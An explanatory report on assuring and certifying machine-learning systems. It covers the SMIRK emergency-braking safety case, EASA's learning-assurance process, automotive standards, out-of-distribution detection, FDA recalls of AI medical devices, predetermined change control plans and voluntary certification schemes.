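| The data represent British roads | Counts of images by weather, light and damage to the sign | The camera that took the photographs performs like the car's camera |
| The detector meets the requirement on new images | A test report from a separate team | The test images resemble what the car will meet |
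| It still works once installed | Tests of the whole car | The rest of the car uses the detector's output as planned |

Writing down the assumptions lets a reviewer check them. For example, a car that slows at a comfortable 2.5 metres per second squared needs about 36 metres to stop from 30 mph, so 80 metres is more than enough. From 60 mph it needs about 144 metres, so the first sub-claim fails if the car will approach stop signs at that speed, however good the detector is.

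The wording of the requirement also matters, because "95% of frames" could mean 95% of the frames for each sign or 95% of all frames combined. On the second reading, a detector could miss one stop sign in 20 in every frame and still meet the requirement. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) describes writing traceable safety requirements as one of the most significant challenges in this field.

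### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

AMLAS, from the University of York, is the best-known method for building an assurance case for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. The method covers only the learned component and mainly concerns models that developers train on labelled data and then leave unchanged.

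*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, published with the software and data behind it. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of the "safety cage", rejects objects that look unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks and a few common-sense rules, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

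**Scoping** is the first stage. At a workshop on hazards, the team found that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian or brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas ghost braking gives the driver no chance to react. The team also limited the operational domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

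The second stage turns the hazards into requirements for the learned component. SMIRK has six performance requirements and four robustness requirements. The main one is 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. The team took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in feasibility and system tests. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries, so a reviewer could fairly ask why it isn't 99%.

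For data management, the team wrote 20 requirements, grouped under the four data properties from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues. They scripted 4,928 simulated scenes using eight human figures and 100 using simple shapes such as cones. Each figure appeared in only one of the three datasets, which were used for development, internal testing and final verification. This was sensible, because a network tested on figures from its training data might only have learned to recognise those figures.

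In the **model learning** stage, the team trained a standard object detector and logged their choices. For **model verification**, engineers from another company in the project, who had not helped develop the model, then tested it on 208,884 images that were new to it.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
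| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates in the first row are cautious, because the team divided by all the images, including about 5,900 with nobody in them.

The requirement in the last row is that 99% of five-frame runs must have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. In the results, Borg and colleagues instead compare the failure rate with a limit of 3%, and conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Neither version meets every requirement as written, because the detector alone produces too many false detections, and adding the safety cage produces too many runs with repeated misses.

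The safety cage also affected people unequally. The only adult man in the verification images was a construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images, but with the safety cage, misses rose to 2,600. For the adult woman, they rose only from 74 to 87. The development data had no figure in work clothes, which probably explains why the cage rejected the man as an anomaly. In operation, one such rejection would stop SMIRK from braking for him, because the cage never rechecks an object it has rejected. The published log of known errors lists distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not this problem.

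The final stage, **deployment**, tests the component inside the whole system. The team chose 25 scenes with pedestrians out of 2,430 possible combinations, enough to cover every pair of conditions, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked every time, including for the construction worker, and never braked for a simple shape. In two of the original 25 scenes, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and SMIRK barely slowed the car before the impact. The test still counts as a pass because the requirement is to start braking.

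Even if those 50 tests were independent random samples of real driving, the rule of three would support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake in at most 6% of such cases.

### What SMIRK's safety case takes for granted

Several claims in SMIRK's safety case hold only under conditions that nobody has tested. The argument assumes that engineers working on the whole vehicle set the right safety requirements, a task AMLAS leaves to the wider safety process. The argument also excludes deliberate attacks.

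The largest condition is the simulator. It labels its own images, so the team could assume the labels were accurate, and the scenery barely changes apart from moving clouds. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and so does every simple shape. Real roads have dogs, bins and shadows that might look like people, but the simulator contains only what programmers put in it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

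They also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the records of what each partner had done. A certifier would normally want those records, so companies may be even less willing to publish safety cases for products they sell.

Most of the other published examples are also research systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that also runs in a simulator and follows spoken-style instructions such as "turn left". Unlike SMIRK's, this safety case has to cover the hazard of a passenger asking the car to do something dangerous.

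AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other items, and the SMIRK team needed all of them even though its case covered only one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work and for concentrating on development rather than on systems that change after release.

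### Learning assurance in aviation

Trace links and coverage measurements fail for trained networks, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) replaces them with what it calls learning assurance. The aim is to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform well enough on inputs it hasn't seen.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's process, which it developed with the Swiss company Daedalean, is a W, because a learned model needs two descents and two climbs:

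1. Write requirements for the learned component, including its operational domain, and for the data.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and plan the training.
3. Train the model and verify it.
4. Convert the verified model into a form that runs on the aircraft's hardware.
5. Verify the converted model on that hardware.
6. Check the data and the learning process again, and test the component against its original requirements.

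The middle peak of the W is the trained model at the end of step 3. The second half exists because conversion can change the model's behaviour, for instance by rounding its weights to save memory. A test on the developer's workstation provides little evidence of errors introduced afterwards.

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets more detailed data requirements than AMLAS does. Applicants must specify where the data came from, how people labelled them, how accurate they must be, and how to protect them from corruption. Applicants must also address whether the data are complete and representative, and how independent the training and test sets are.

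The amount of evidence EASA expects depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention |

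These levels describe how work is divided between people and machines. They are separate from software levels A to E, which classify how severe a failure would be, so wrong output from a Level 1 assistant could still lead a pilot into a serious accident.

EASA published NPA 2025-07, its proposal for formal specifications, on 10 November 2025. It presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and hopes to extend the framework to other parts of aviation later. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue of the concept paper to support further rulemaking. NPA 2025-07 was still a proposal that September, when EASA described its work to Asia-Pacific regulators for a conference.

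### The joint standard, and what is flying

Regulators set the objectives, but manufacturers need an agreed way to meet them. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International has worked on this since 2019. Its standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe a cautious first issue, which covers only models that are trained on labelled data and don't change after release, and only up to Level C. It excludes information security and human factors. The committee defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, and treats this as a single unit for assurance. Including the data processing in what a certificate covers is practical, because a mistake in the code that resizes a model's images can make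 the model fail.

The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. At that time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The target has since slipped to the end of December 2026, and EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027.

Stopping at Level C makes sense given the limits of testing. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for failures of that severity is one in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system meets this limit takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred copies running continuously could complete in about four months. No feasible test could support the equivalent claim for catastrophic failures. If the new process misses something at Level C, testing and early service have a reasonable chance of revealing it.

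Little has been published about which machine-learning systems have been approved for flight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) wrote in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that there were still technical and procedural barriers to using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems, and that American and European policies differed. In its 2026 account, EASA lists uses that the industry is exploring, such as assistance to aircrew and predictive maintenance, but names no machine-learning system that it has approved for a safety-critical function in flight. The standardised version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu looks up its advice in large tables instead of using the prototype's neural networks.

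### Standards for road vehicles

The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian because its model isn't good enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a lifecycle for AI components. According to Chen and colleagues, it covers hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring on the road.

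UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. Much of the standard consists of prompts about things a developer might have forgotten, and an independent assessor reviews the safety case. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for safety. That gives developers more freedom than aviation's lists of objectives, but it also makes the quality of the result depend heavily on the assessor.

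An assessor applying ISO/PAS 8800 to SMIRK would look closely at the lack of work clothes in the development data. Under UL 4600, the assessor would ask wider questions, such as what happens when SMIRK brakes while another driver is following too closely.

### The Nimrod and the problem of confirmation bias

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people write them to support a conclusion they have already accepted. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and left about 40% of the hazards open. The people who wrote it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as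 paperwork. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fire.

The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She recommended looking instead for ways the system could be unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

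SMIRK is a mild example. Its team was careful and had no product to sell, yet the paper compares one result with a looser limit than the written requirement and does not discuss the rise in misses for the construction worker. Both may have been simple oversights, but people check a disappointing result more thoroughly than a welcome one, so mistakes that favour the conclusion are more likely to go uncorrected.

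Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. His review recommended making them shorter and clearer, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would think about what could go wrong.

### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

A certifier reading a long safety case might want to know how likely its main claim is to be true. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this. Most assign a numerical degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the numbers into one for the main claim.

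In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others, and five used theories of evidence that allow for ignorance as well as doubt. The inventors had mostly supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible-looking answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to those examples and found that every method could produce an implausible result. They concluded that the methods needed much more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to release a critical system.

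It is easy to see how such a calculation can go wrong. Take a safety case with 34 items, as in AMLAS, and suppose that a method simply averages the confidence in each. If 33 items are perfect and the test results are worthless, the average is still 97%. Multiplying avoids that problem but needs an assumption about independence. If each item has a 99% chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, all 34 are sound with a probability of

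0.99³⁴ ≈ 71%.

If the documents aren't independent, the true figure could be anywhere from 66% to 99%, a range too wide to be much help to a certifier. Independence is a poor assumption because the same careless engineer may have written several of them.

This objection doesn't apply to every use of probability in a safety case. A failure rate from a million independent tests is a measurement, and the conservative Bayesian method in the section on failure rates makes explicit which prior beliefs it needs. The problem is giving a precise number to a judgement such as "the reviewers were competent" and then treating the result as a measurement.

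### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, the most thorough reply to these criticisms. Its users search for **defeaters**, which are reasons a safety case's argument might be wrong, and record them in the case itself. They must either answer each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

In Paterson and colleagues' example of a stop-sign detector, the developers found too few images with heavy rain and added artificial ones. Under Assurance 2.0, this shortage would be a defeater of the claim that the data represent British roads, and the artificial images would be the answer. But that answer also has a defeater, because artificial rain may not look like real rain. To answer that, the developers would need some photographs of real rain for comparison.

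Assurance 2.0 also limits the kinds of step an argument may take, so that a reviewer can spot unsupported steps. One permitted step replaces a claim with another that should be equivalent or more useful. The argument for a version of SMIRK for real cars would need this step to get from "detects simulated pedestrians" to "detects pedestrians". The step would need a separate claim that the network processes simulated and real pedestrians similarly, and a reviewer would see that this claim lacked evidence.

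The stated goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. In practice, nobody can know that they have found every defeater. Chen and colleagues, who use the method, still list confirmation bias among its weaknesses, because whoever writes the argument may also choose the defeaters. A developer could easily answer twenty weak defeaters and omit a serious one.

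It therefore helps if someone other than the developer does the search. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, recommends a separate assurance team that builds its own test set, looks for rare and difficult cases, and keeps the data from the developers until the model is final. Publication also helps. Anyone can find the discrepancy in SMIRK's limits because Borg and colleagues published both the requirement and the result. A commercial safety case usually has far fewer readers, so a certifier should at least insist on reviewers whom the developer doesn't choose.

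General-purpose models put more strain on the approach, since developers discover many of their abilities only after training and may not control later updates.

### From good process to a safe product

Records of good engineering can settle some questions quite well, such as whether somebody removed the German road signs from a British dataset, tested the model on images its developers had never seen, and repeated the tests after moving the model to the car's computer. Each step guards against a known problem, and a developer who skipped these steps would deserve much less trust.

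But the same steps can lead to models of very different quality. Two teams could follow AMLAS equally carefully and end up with detectors that miss 1% and 5% of pedestrians, and both would meet SMIRK's limit of 7%. The records also don't cover hazards that nobody thought of. Aviation has long accepted that following a process has limits as evidence, even for ordinary software. Under DO-178C, a developer who meets all the objectives for a level, even Level A, cannot claim any particular failure rate on that basis alone. The same caution should apply to learned systems, whose developers have much less experience of which steps prevent accidents.

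## What happens after approval: changed conditions, updates and recalls

A certifier approves a road-sign classifier on evidence about one version of the model, one type of camera, and the roads as they looked when photographed. All of these can later change without any change to the certificate.

### Why approval evidence ages

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those in its training or test data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several kinds. If *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, the main ones are:

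- Covariate shift: the mix of images, *p*(*x*), changes, but the right label for each image, *p*(*y*|*x*), does not. For example, a model that learned from daytime photographs starts working at night.
- Label shift: some labels become more or less common, so *p*(*y*) changes, but each type of sign looks the same as before. This would happen if a city replaced most of its 30 mph signs with 20 mph ones.
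- Concept shift: the images stay the same, but the right answer changes. In September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lights from 30 to 20 mph, so a photograph of such a street with no signs acquired a different correct answer overnight.

Pure concept shift doesn't change the images, so software that looks only at images can't detect it, and somebody has to know about the new law.

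People also change their behaviour in response to a model, which Ashmore and colleagues call an especially pernicious cause of shift. Suppose a hospital model warns that a patient is about to develop a serious infection, and doctors prevent it by giving antibiotics early. The patient's record then makes the warning look like a false alarm. If the developer retrains the model on such records, the model may learn to ignore the kind of patients it used to identify correctly.

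Finally, developers update their models, and test results for the old version don't cover the new one. For the same reason, Waymo's combined crash record is weak evidence of how safe its next release will be.

A model's accuracy can fall while the computer's processor and memory use look normal, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing models in use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods.

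### Three properties of a deployed model

Ashmore and colleagues want a deployed model to be fit for purpose, tolerated and adaptable.

A model is fit for purpose if it performs as well in its actual system as it did during verification. The developer should therefore test it on the hardware that will run it, and keep checking that the software is working. The system should also record the model's inputs so that investigators can reconstruct its behaviour after an accident. Response time is easier to assure for a typical neural network than for much conventional software, because the network does about the same amount of calculation for every image.

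An adaptable model is one that developers can change safely. A car could install an update while parked, locked and empty. A system that can't stop could run two copies of the model and update one while the other works. The developer must also revise the assurance case.

Releasing an update to a fleet gradually is safer, because a bad update sent to every car would give them all the same fault at once. Suppose 1,000 cars try a new version for ten days, each driving 30 miles a day. If nothing goes wrong in those 300,000 miles, the rule of three supports a claim of at most one failure per 100,000 miles. The trial would probably expose a frequent fault, but it is far too short to detect a change in the rate of fatal crashes.

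### Monitors, fallbacks and voting

To tolerate an occasional wrong output, the system has to detect the error and replace the output with something usable.

A monitor, usually a simple program, can detect a classifier's errors, for example by checking the speed limits it reports against a map. It is difficult to decide how strict the monitor should be. The classifier is pointless if the monitor always uses the map's limit, but many errors will get through if it accepts any plausible limit. Ashmore and colleagues list this balance as an open challenge.

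The replacement can come from conventional software, a fixed value or the last output that passed the check. None of these is always safe. A car that keeps using the last accepted speed limit could enter a village at 60 mph, and one that falls back to 20 mph on a motorway could be hit from behind. Handing control to a person takes time, and at 70 mph a car travels about 155 metres in five seconds.

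Developers can also run several models and combine their answers. Like separately written programs, the models may fail together, especially if they learned from the same data. If three models are each wrong on 1% of images, a majority vote will be wrong on about 0.03% of images when the errors are independent, but on about 0.5% when half of each model's errors are on images that all three get wrong. Ashmore and colleagues say it is unclear how much independence developers can achieve this way.

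### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is an attempt to recognise inputs unlike the training data before the system acts on them. A detector scores how familiar each input looks. The simplest score is the highest probability that the model assigns to any label, on the theory that a model will be less confident about an unfamiliar image. Other detectors use the list of numbers that a network calculates just before its final layer. Images of the same type of sign usually produce similar lists, so these detectors measure how far a new list is from the average for each type.

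The developer must then choose a threshold. Researchers usually set it at the score that 95% of familiar images exceed, so the other 5% cause false alarms. They then run the detector on unfamiliar images to find out how many it misses.

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. The models had learned to recognise certain foods, and the detectors had to pick out anything else. The table gives the results for the best detector, averaged over four sorting tasks and two types of network.

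| Unfamiliar images | Missed when 95% of familiar images pass | Missed when 99% pass |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 36% | 55% |
| Non-food items, such as glass and stones | 20% | 37% |
| Unrelated pictures from public datasets | 0% | 0% |
| Artificial camera and data faults | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The 99% column matters because a food company usually can't afford to throw away 5% of its good product, as the 95% setting does. Even at the 95% setting, the best detector accepted 58% of cigarette butts and 91% of wood pellets when sorting almonds.

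In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet, using 655 pictures in its validation set that showed something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of them at the 95% setting. On 11 older test sets, the best detectors for one strong model missed between 1.2% and 48.2%.

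This is close to a worst case, since these pictures had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. Missing names help to explain the failures. When the researchers gave a model the names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, it could tell the objects apart and missed only 6%. But a developer can't supply names for objects that nobody has anticipated.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that works well in one domain may not work well in another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 domains, and the one with the best average still failed badly on ImageNet. A certifier should therefore ask for results on the kinds of strange input that the system could meet. Hodge and colleagues also recommend writing the requirement as a measurable target, with stated rates of false alarms and detection, rather than asking for "a robust OOD detector".

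### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a much better detector would have trouble with rare events. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is dangerously unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of those and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of a million images:

- 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 95 of them;
- 999,900 are ordinary, and the detector gives a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

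Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are right, or about one in 106. At the 5% false-alarm rate common in research, about one in 527 would be right. For half the alerts to be right, the detector could give a false alarm on no more than about one in 10,500 ordinary images.

AUROC, the summary score that researchers report most often, doesn't reveal this problem. It is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar images are. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when unfamiliar images are rare.

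Whether so many false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. A camera that takes ten images a second would produce an average of six false alarms a minute. That might be acceptable if each one made the car check its map, but not if each one made it brake. A second detector could also help. If it had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, 47% of the alerts on which both agreed would be correct, and the pair would still catch 90% of the dangerous images. Two detectors that rely on the same network are unlikely to be that independent.

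It is easier to notice a general change in conditions. If a detector normally flags 1% of images and a dirty lens raises this to 2%, a hundred images will probably not reveal the difference. In 10,000 images, alerts would rise from about 100 to about 200, far too large an increase to be chance. But by then the car has already acted on most of those images.

### How approved medical devices have fared

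Medicine offers some of the best public evidence about AI products after release, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the AI devices it has authorised and of the devices manufacturers have recalled.

An influential early warning concerned a model that Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, supplied without FDA authorisation. The model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation using records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight of those alerts was right. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.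 Differences between hospitals, or in how each study defined sepsis, may explain part of the gap, but hospitals still could not rely on Epic's figures.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised AI medical devices with the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a prospective trial in patients.

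Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them repeatedly, in 182 recall events. A recall can be a withdrawal from the market or a correction, such as a software fix. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43%) came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The pattern is similar when each device is counted only once, so that a few devices with many recalls can't distort the figure. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and 8.2% within five years.

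Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for medical specialty, year of authorisation and type of manufacturer. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products quickly. Such companies might also have more customers and better systems for noticing faults.

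In a follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices and found a weaker link between recalls and missing evidence. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, with a median delay of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
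| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference is threefold, but it shrinks when the analysis accounts for other device features. For a typical device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Products that combined software with hardware were much more clearly associated with recalls, at 4.45 times the rate of standalone software.

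This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalls to analyze and used a method that deliberately shrinks weak associations. The study also isn't an independent repeat, since both samples came from the same FDA list. The data for the 2026 study stop slightly earlier, in August 2024. Missing clinical evidence is a reasonable warning sign, but neither study shows that requiring a trial would have prevented a given number of recalls.

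### Failures that never become recalls

A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, traces it to the device and takes action. If a tool fails to mark a tumour on a scan and the radiologist misses it too, months may pass before anyone finds the tumour, and the hospital may never connect the delay with the software. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so a company could have repaired a serious fault without appearing in their data.

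The study by Ren and colleagues suggests how patchy reporting is. They searched an American database of adverse events and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no reports or notices for 826 of the 903 devices. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, more than half of all the recalled devices. Some reports may exist under product names that the search didn't match.

A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that a device works well. It could mean that the device rarely fails, that few hospitals use it, or that nobody checks its answers. Comparing recall rates can also penalise careful manufacturers, because a manufacturer that finds half of its product's faults may issue more recalls than one that finds a twentieth.

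Recalls also don't measure benefit. A tool could perform exactly as labeled and still make no difference to patients. Few cleared devices have been tested for this benefit, according to the article *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### Approving changes in advance

If every significant update needs a new application, a manufacturer may leave an outdated model on the market. If no update needs one, the original approval soon means little. The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its application and the agency approves them along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

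1. A description of each planned modification, including the performance the modified device should achieve.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing each modification, with the criteria it must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together, and of how the protocol reduces the risks.

Plans are optional and cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the device within its intended use. A plan to "improve accuracy with new data" would be too vague. If an update isn't in the plan or fails the plan's tests, the manufacturer can't use the plan to release it and must work out whether it needs a new application.

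According to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, a 510(k) applicant who claims equivalence to a device with a predetermined change control plan must compare the new product with the version FDA originally reviewed. The applicant therefore cannot rely on an updated version that FDA has never examined.

Most manufacturers don't yet use predetermined change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, and that 15 of these were in radiology.

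One plan in use covers Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for an update. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly identifies). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The manufacturer also had to show that performance for subgroups of patients was not meaningfully worse than in the previous version.

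These are sensible conditions, but the last one could allow a slow decline over many updates. If each version may be up to two percentage points worse for some group than the version before, the fifth update could be ten points worse than the original. Comparing every update with the original would prevent this. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass a test by luck. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tries 20 such models has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, so the protocol should limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

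There is little evidence yet on whether plans make devices safer. At the first-year recall rate Lee and colleagues found, the 28 devices from 2024 would have about one recall in total. With so few recalls, a comparison would not reveal an effect even if plans halved or doubled the risk.

Other regulators are adopting the idea anyway. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes that the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would also introduce change control plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators finalised principles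 for such plans in August 2026.

The main limitation is that a plan can include only changes that somebody foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate what changes they will need. A manufacturer can easily plan to retrain a scan reader for a new model of scanner. It is harder to plan changes to a medical chatbot built on another company's language model, because that company decides when and how the model changes. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on sale.

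## Certification schemes: theory, surveys and field studies

Every device in the FDA's recall figures had the agency's authorisation, so those figures can't show whether authorised devices are safer than unauthorised ones. Where certification is voluntary, researchers can compare certified and uncertified products, and they can experiment with how companies choose and pay their auditors. Few AI schemes have run long enough for either kind of study, so some of the best evidence comes from privacy seals on websites and pollution audits in India.

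### What a certificate tells an outsider

Cihon and colleagues begin with information asymmetry, meaning that a developer knows much more about its AI system than customers or regulators do. A customer can't easily tell which supplier is good, or check later that the chosen supplier is keeping its promises. Some facts about a system, which the paper calls "credence attributes", emerge only from many observations. One rejected job applicant can't tell whether a hiring tool is biased, for example, but somebody with records of 10,000 decisions might. Outsiders can't observe other facts at all, such as whether the developer tested the system properly before release. Checking these "Potemkin attributes" requires access to the company.

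A certifier can collect the 10,000 decisions or visit the company, and then publish the result. This informs customers and gives the developer a reason to improve, because good practice now earns public recognition. Both benefits disappear if a developer can get the certificate without changing anything. The paper calls this symbol-substance decoupling, where the certificate is the symbol and the practice behind it is the substance.

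Management research suggests that assessors should be qualified and independent, collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and return regularly. It also suggests that failing should have consequences for the applicant, such as lost customers. But if added checks make the assessment too burdensome, sound companies may not apply.

Cihon and colleagues are fairly optimistic that this can work. They cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. These are correlations, however, and well-run companies may have been more likely to apply for certification.

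The second kind of failure, means-ends decoupling, occurs when companies meet the criteria and the original problem remains. The paper describes three causes:

- The criteria ignore local or changing circumstances. A rule that requires a particular demographically diverse dataset will hold developers back once a better one exists.
- Meeting the criteria causes harm elsewhere. A higher performance standard might require more computing power and so more energy.
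- The criteria prescribe actions so rigidly that a company can't use a better solution of its own.

### Seven early programmes and a missing one

In 2021 Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven programmes and proposals and rated four types of certification on feasibility and on how well they avoided the two kinds of decoupling.

| Type | Programmes reviewed | Feasibility | Certificate matches practice | Criteria serve the goal |
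|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification of AI systems | European Commission proposal, for low-risk systems | High | Low | Medium |
| Third-party certification of AI systems | European Commission proposal, for high-risk systems; IEEE; Malta; Australian proposal | Medium | High (medium in the paper's text) | Medium |
| Third-party certification of people | Queen's University, Canada; Finland's *Elements of AI* course | Medium | Low | Low |
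| Third-party certification of organisations | Australian proposal; Danish label | Medium | High | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and most of the programmes had no results to check them against. The Australian government had not adopted its chief scientist's proposal, the IEEE and Danish schemes were still in development, and Malta's had received no applications. Only the Finnish course had attracted large numbers, with more than 500,000 sign-ups. To earn its certificate, participants had to complete 90% of the exercises and score at least 50%, which is reasonable for a civics course but is little evidence that someone can build a safe system.

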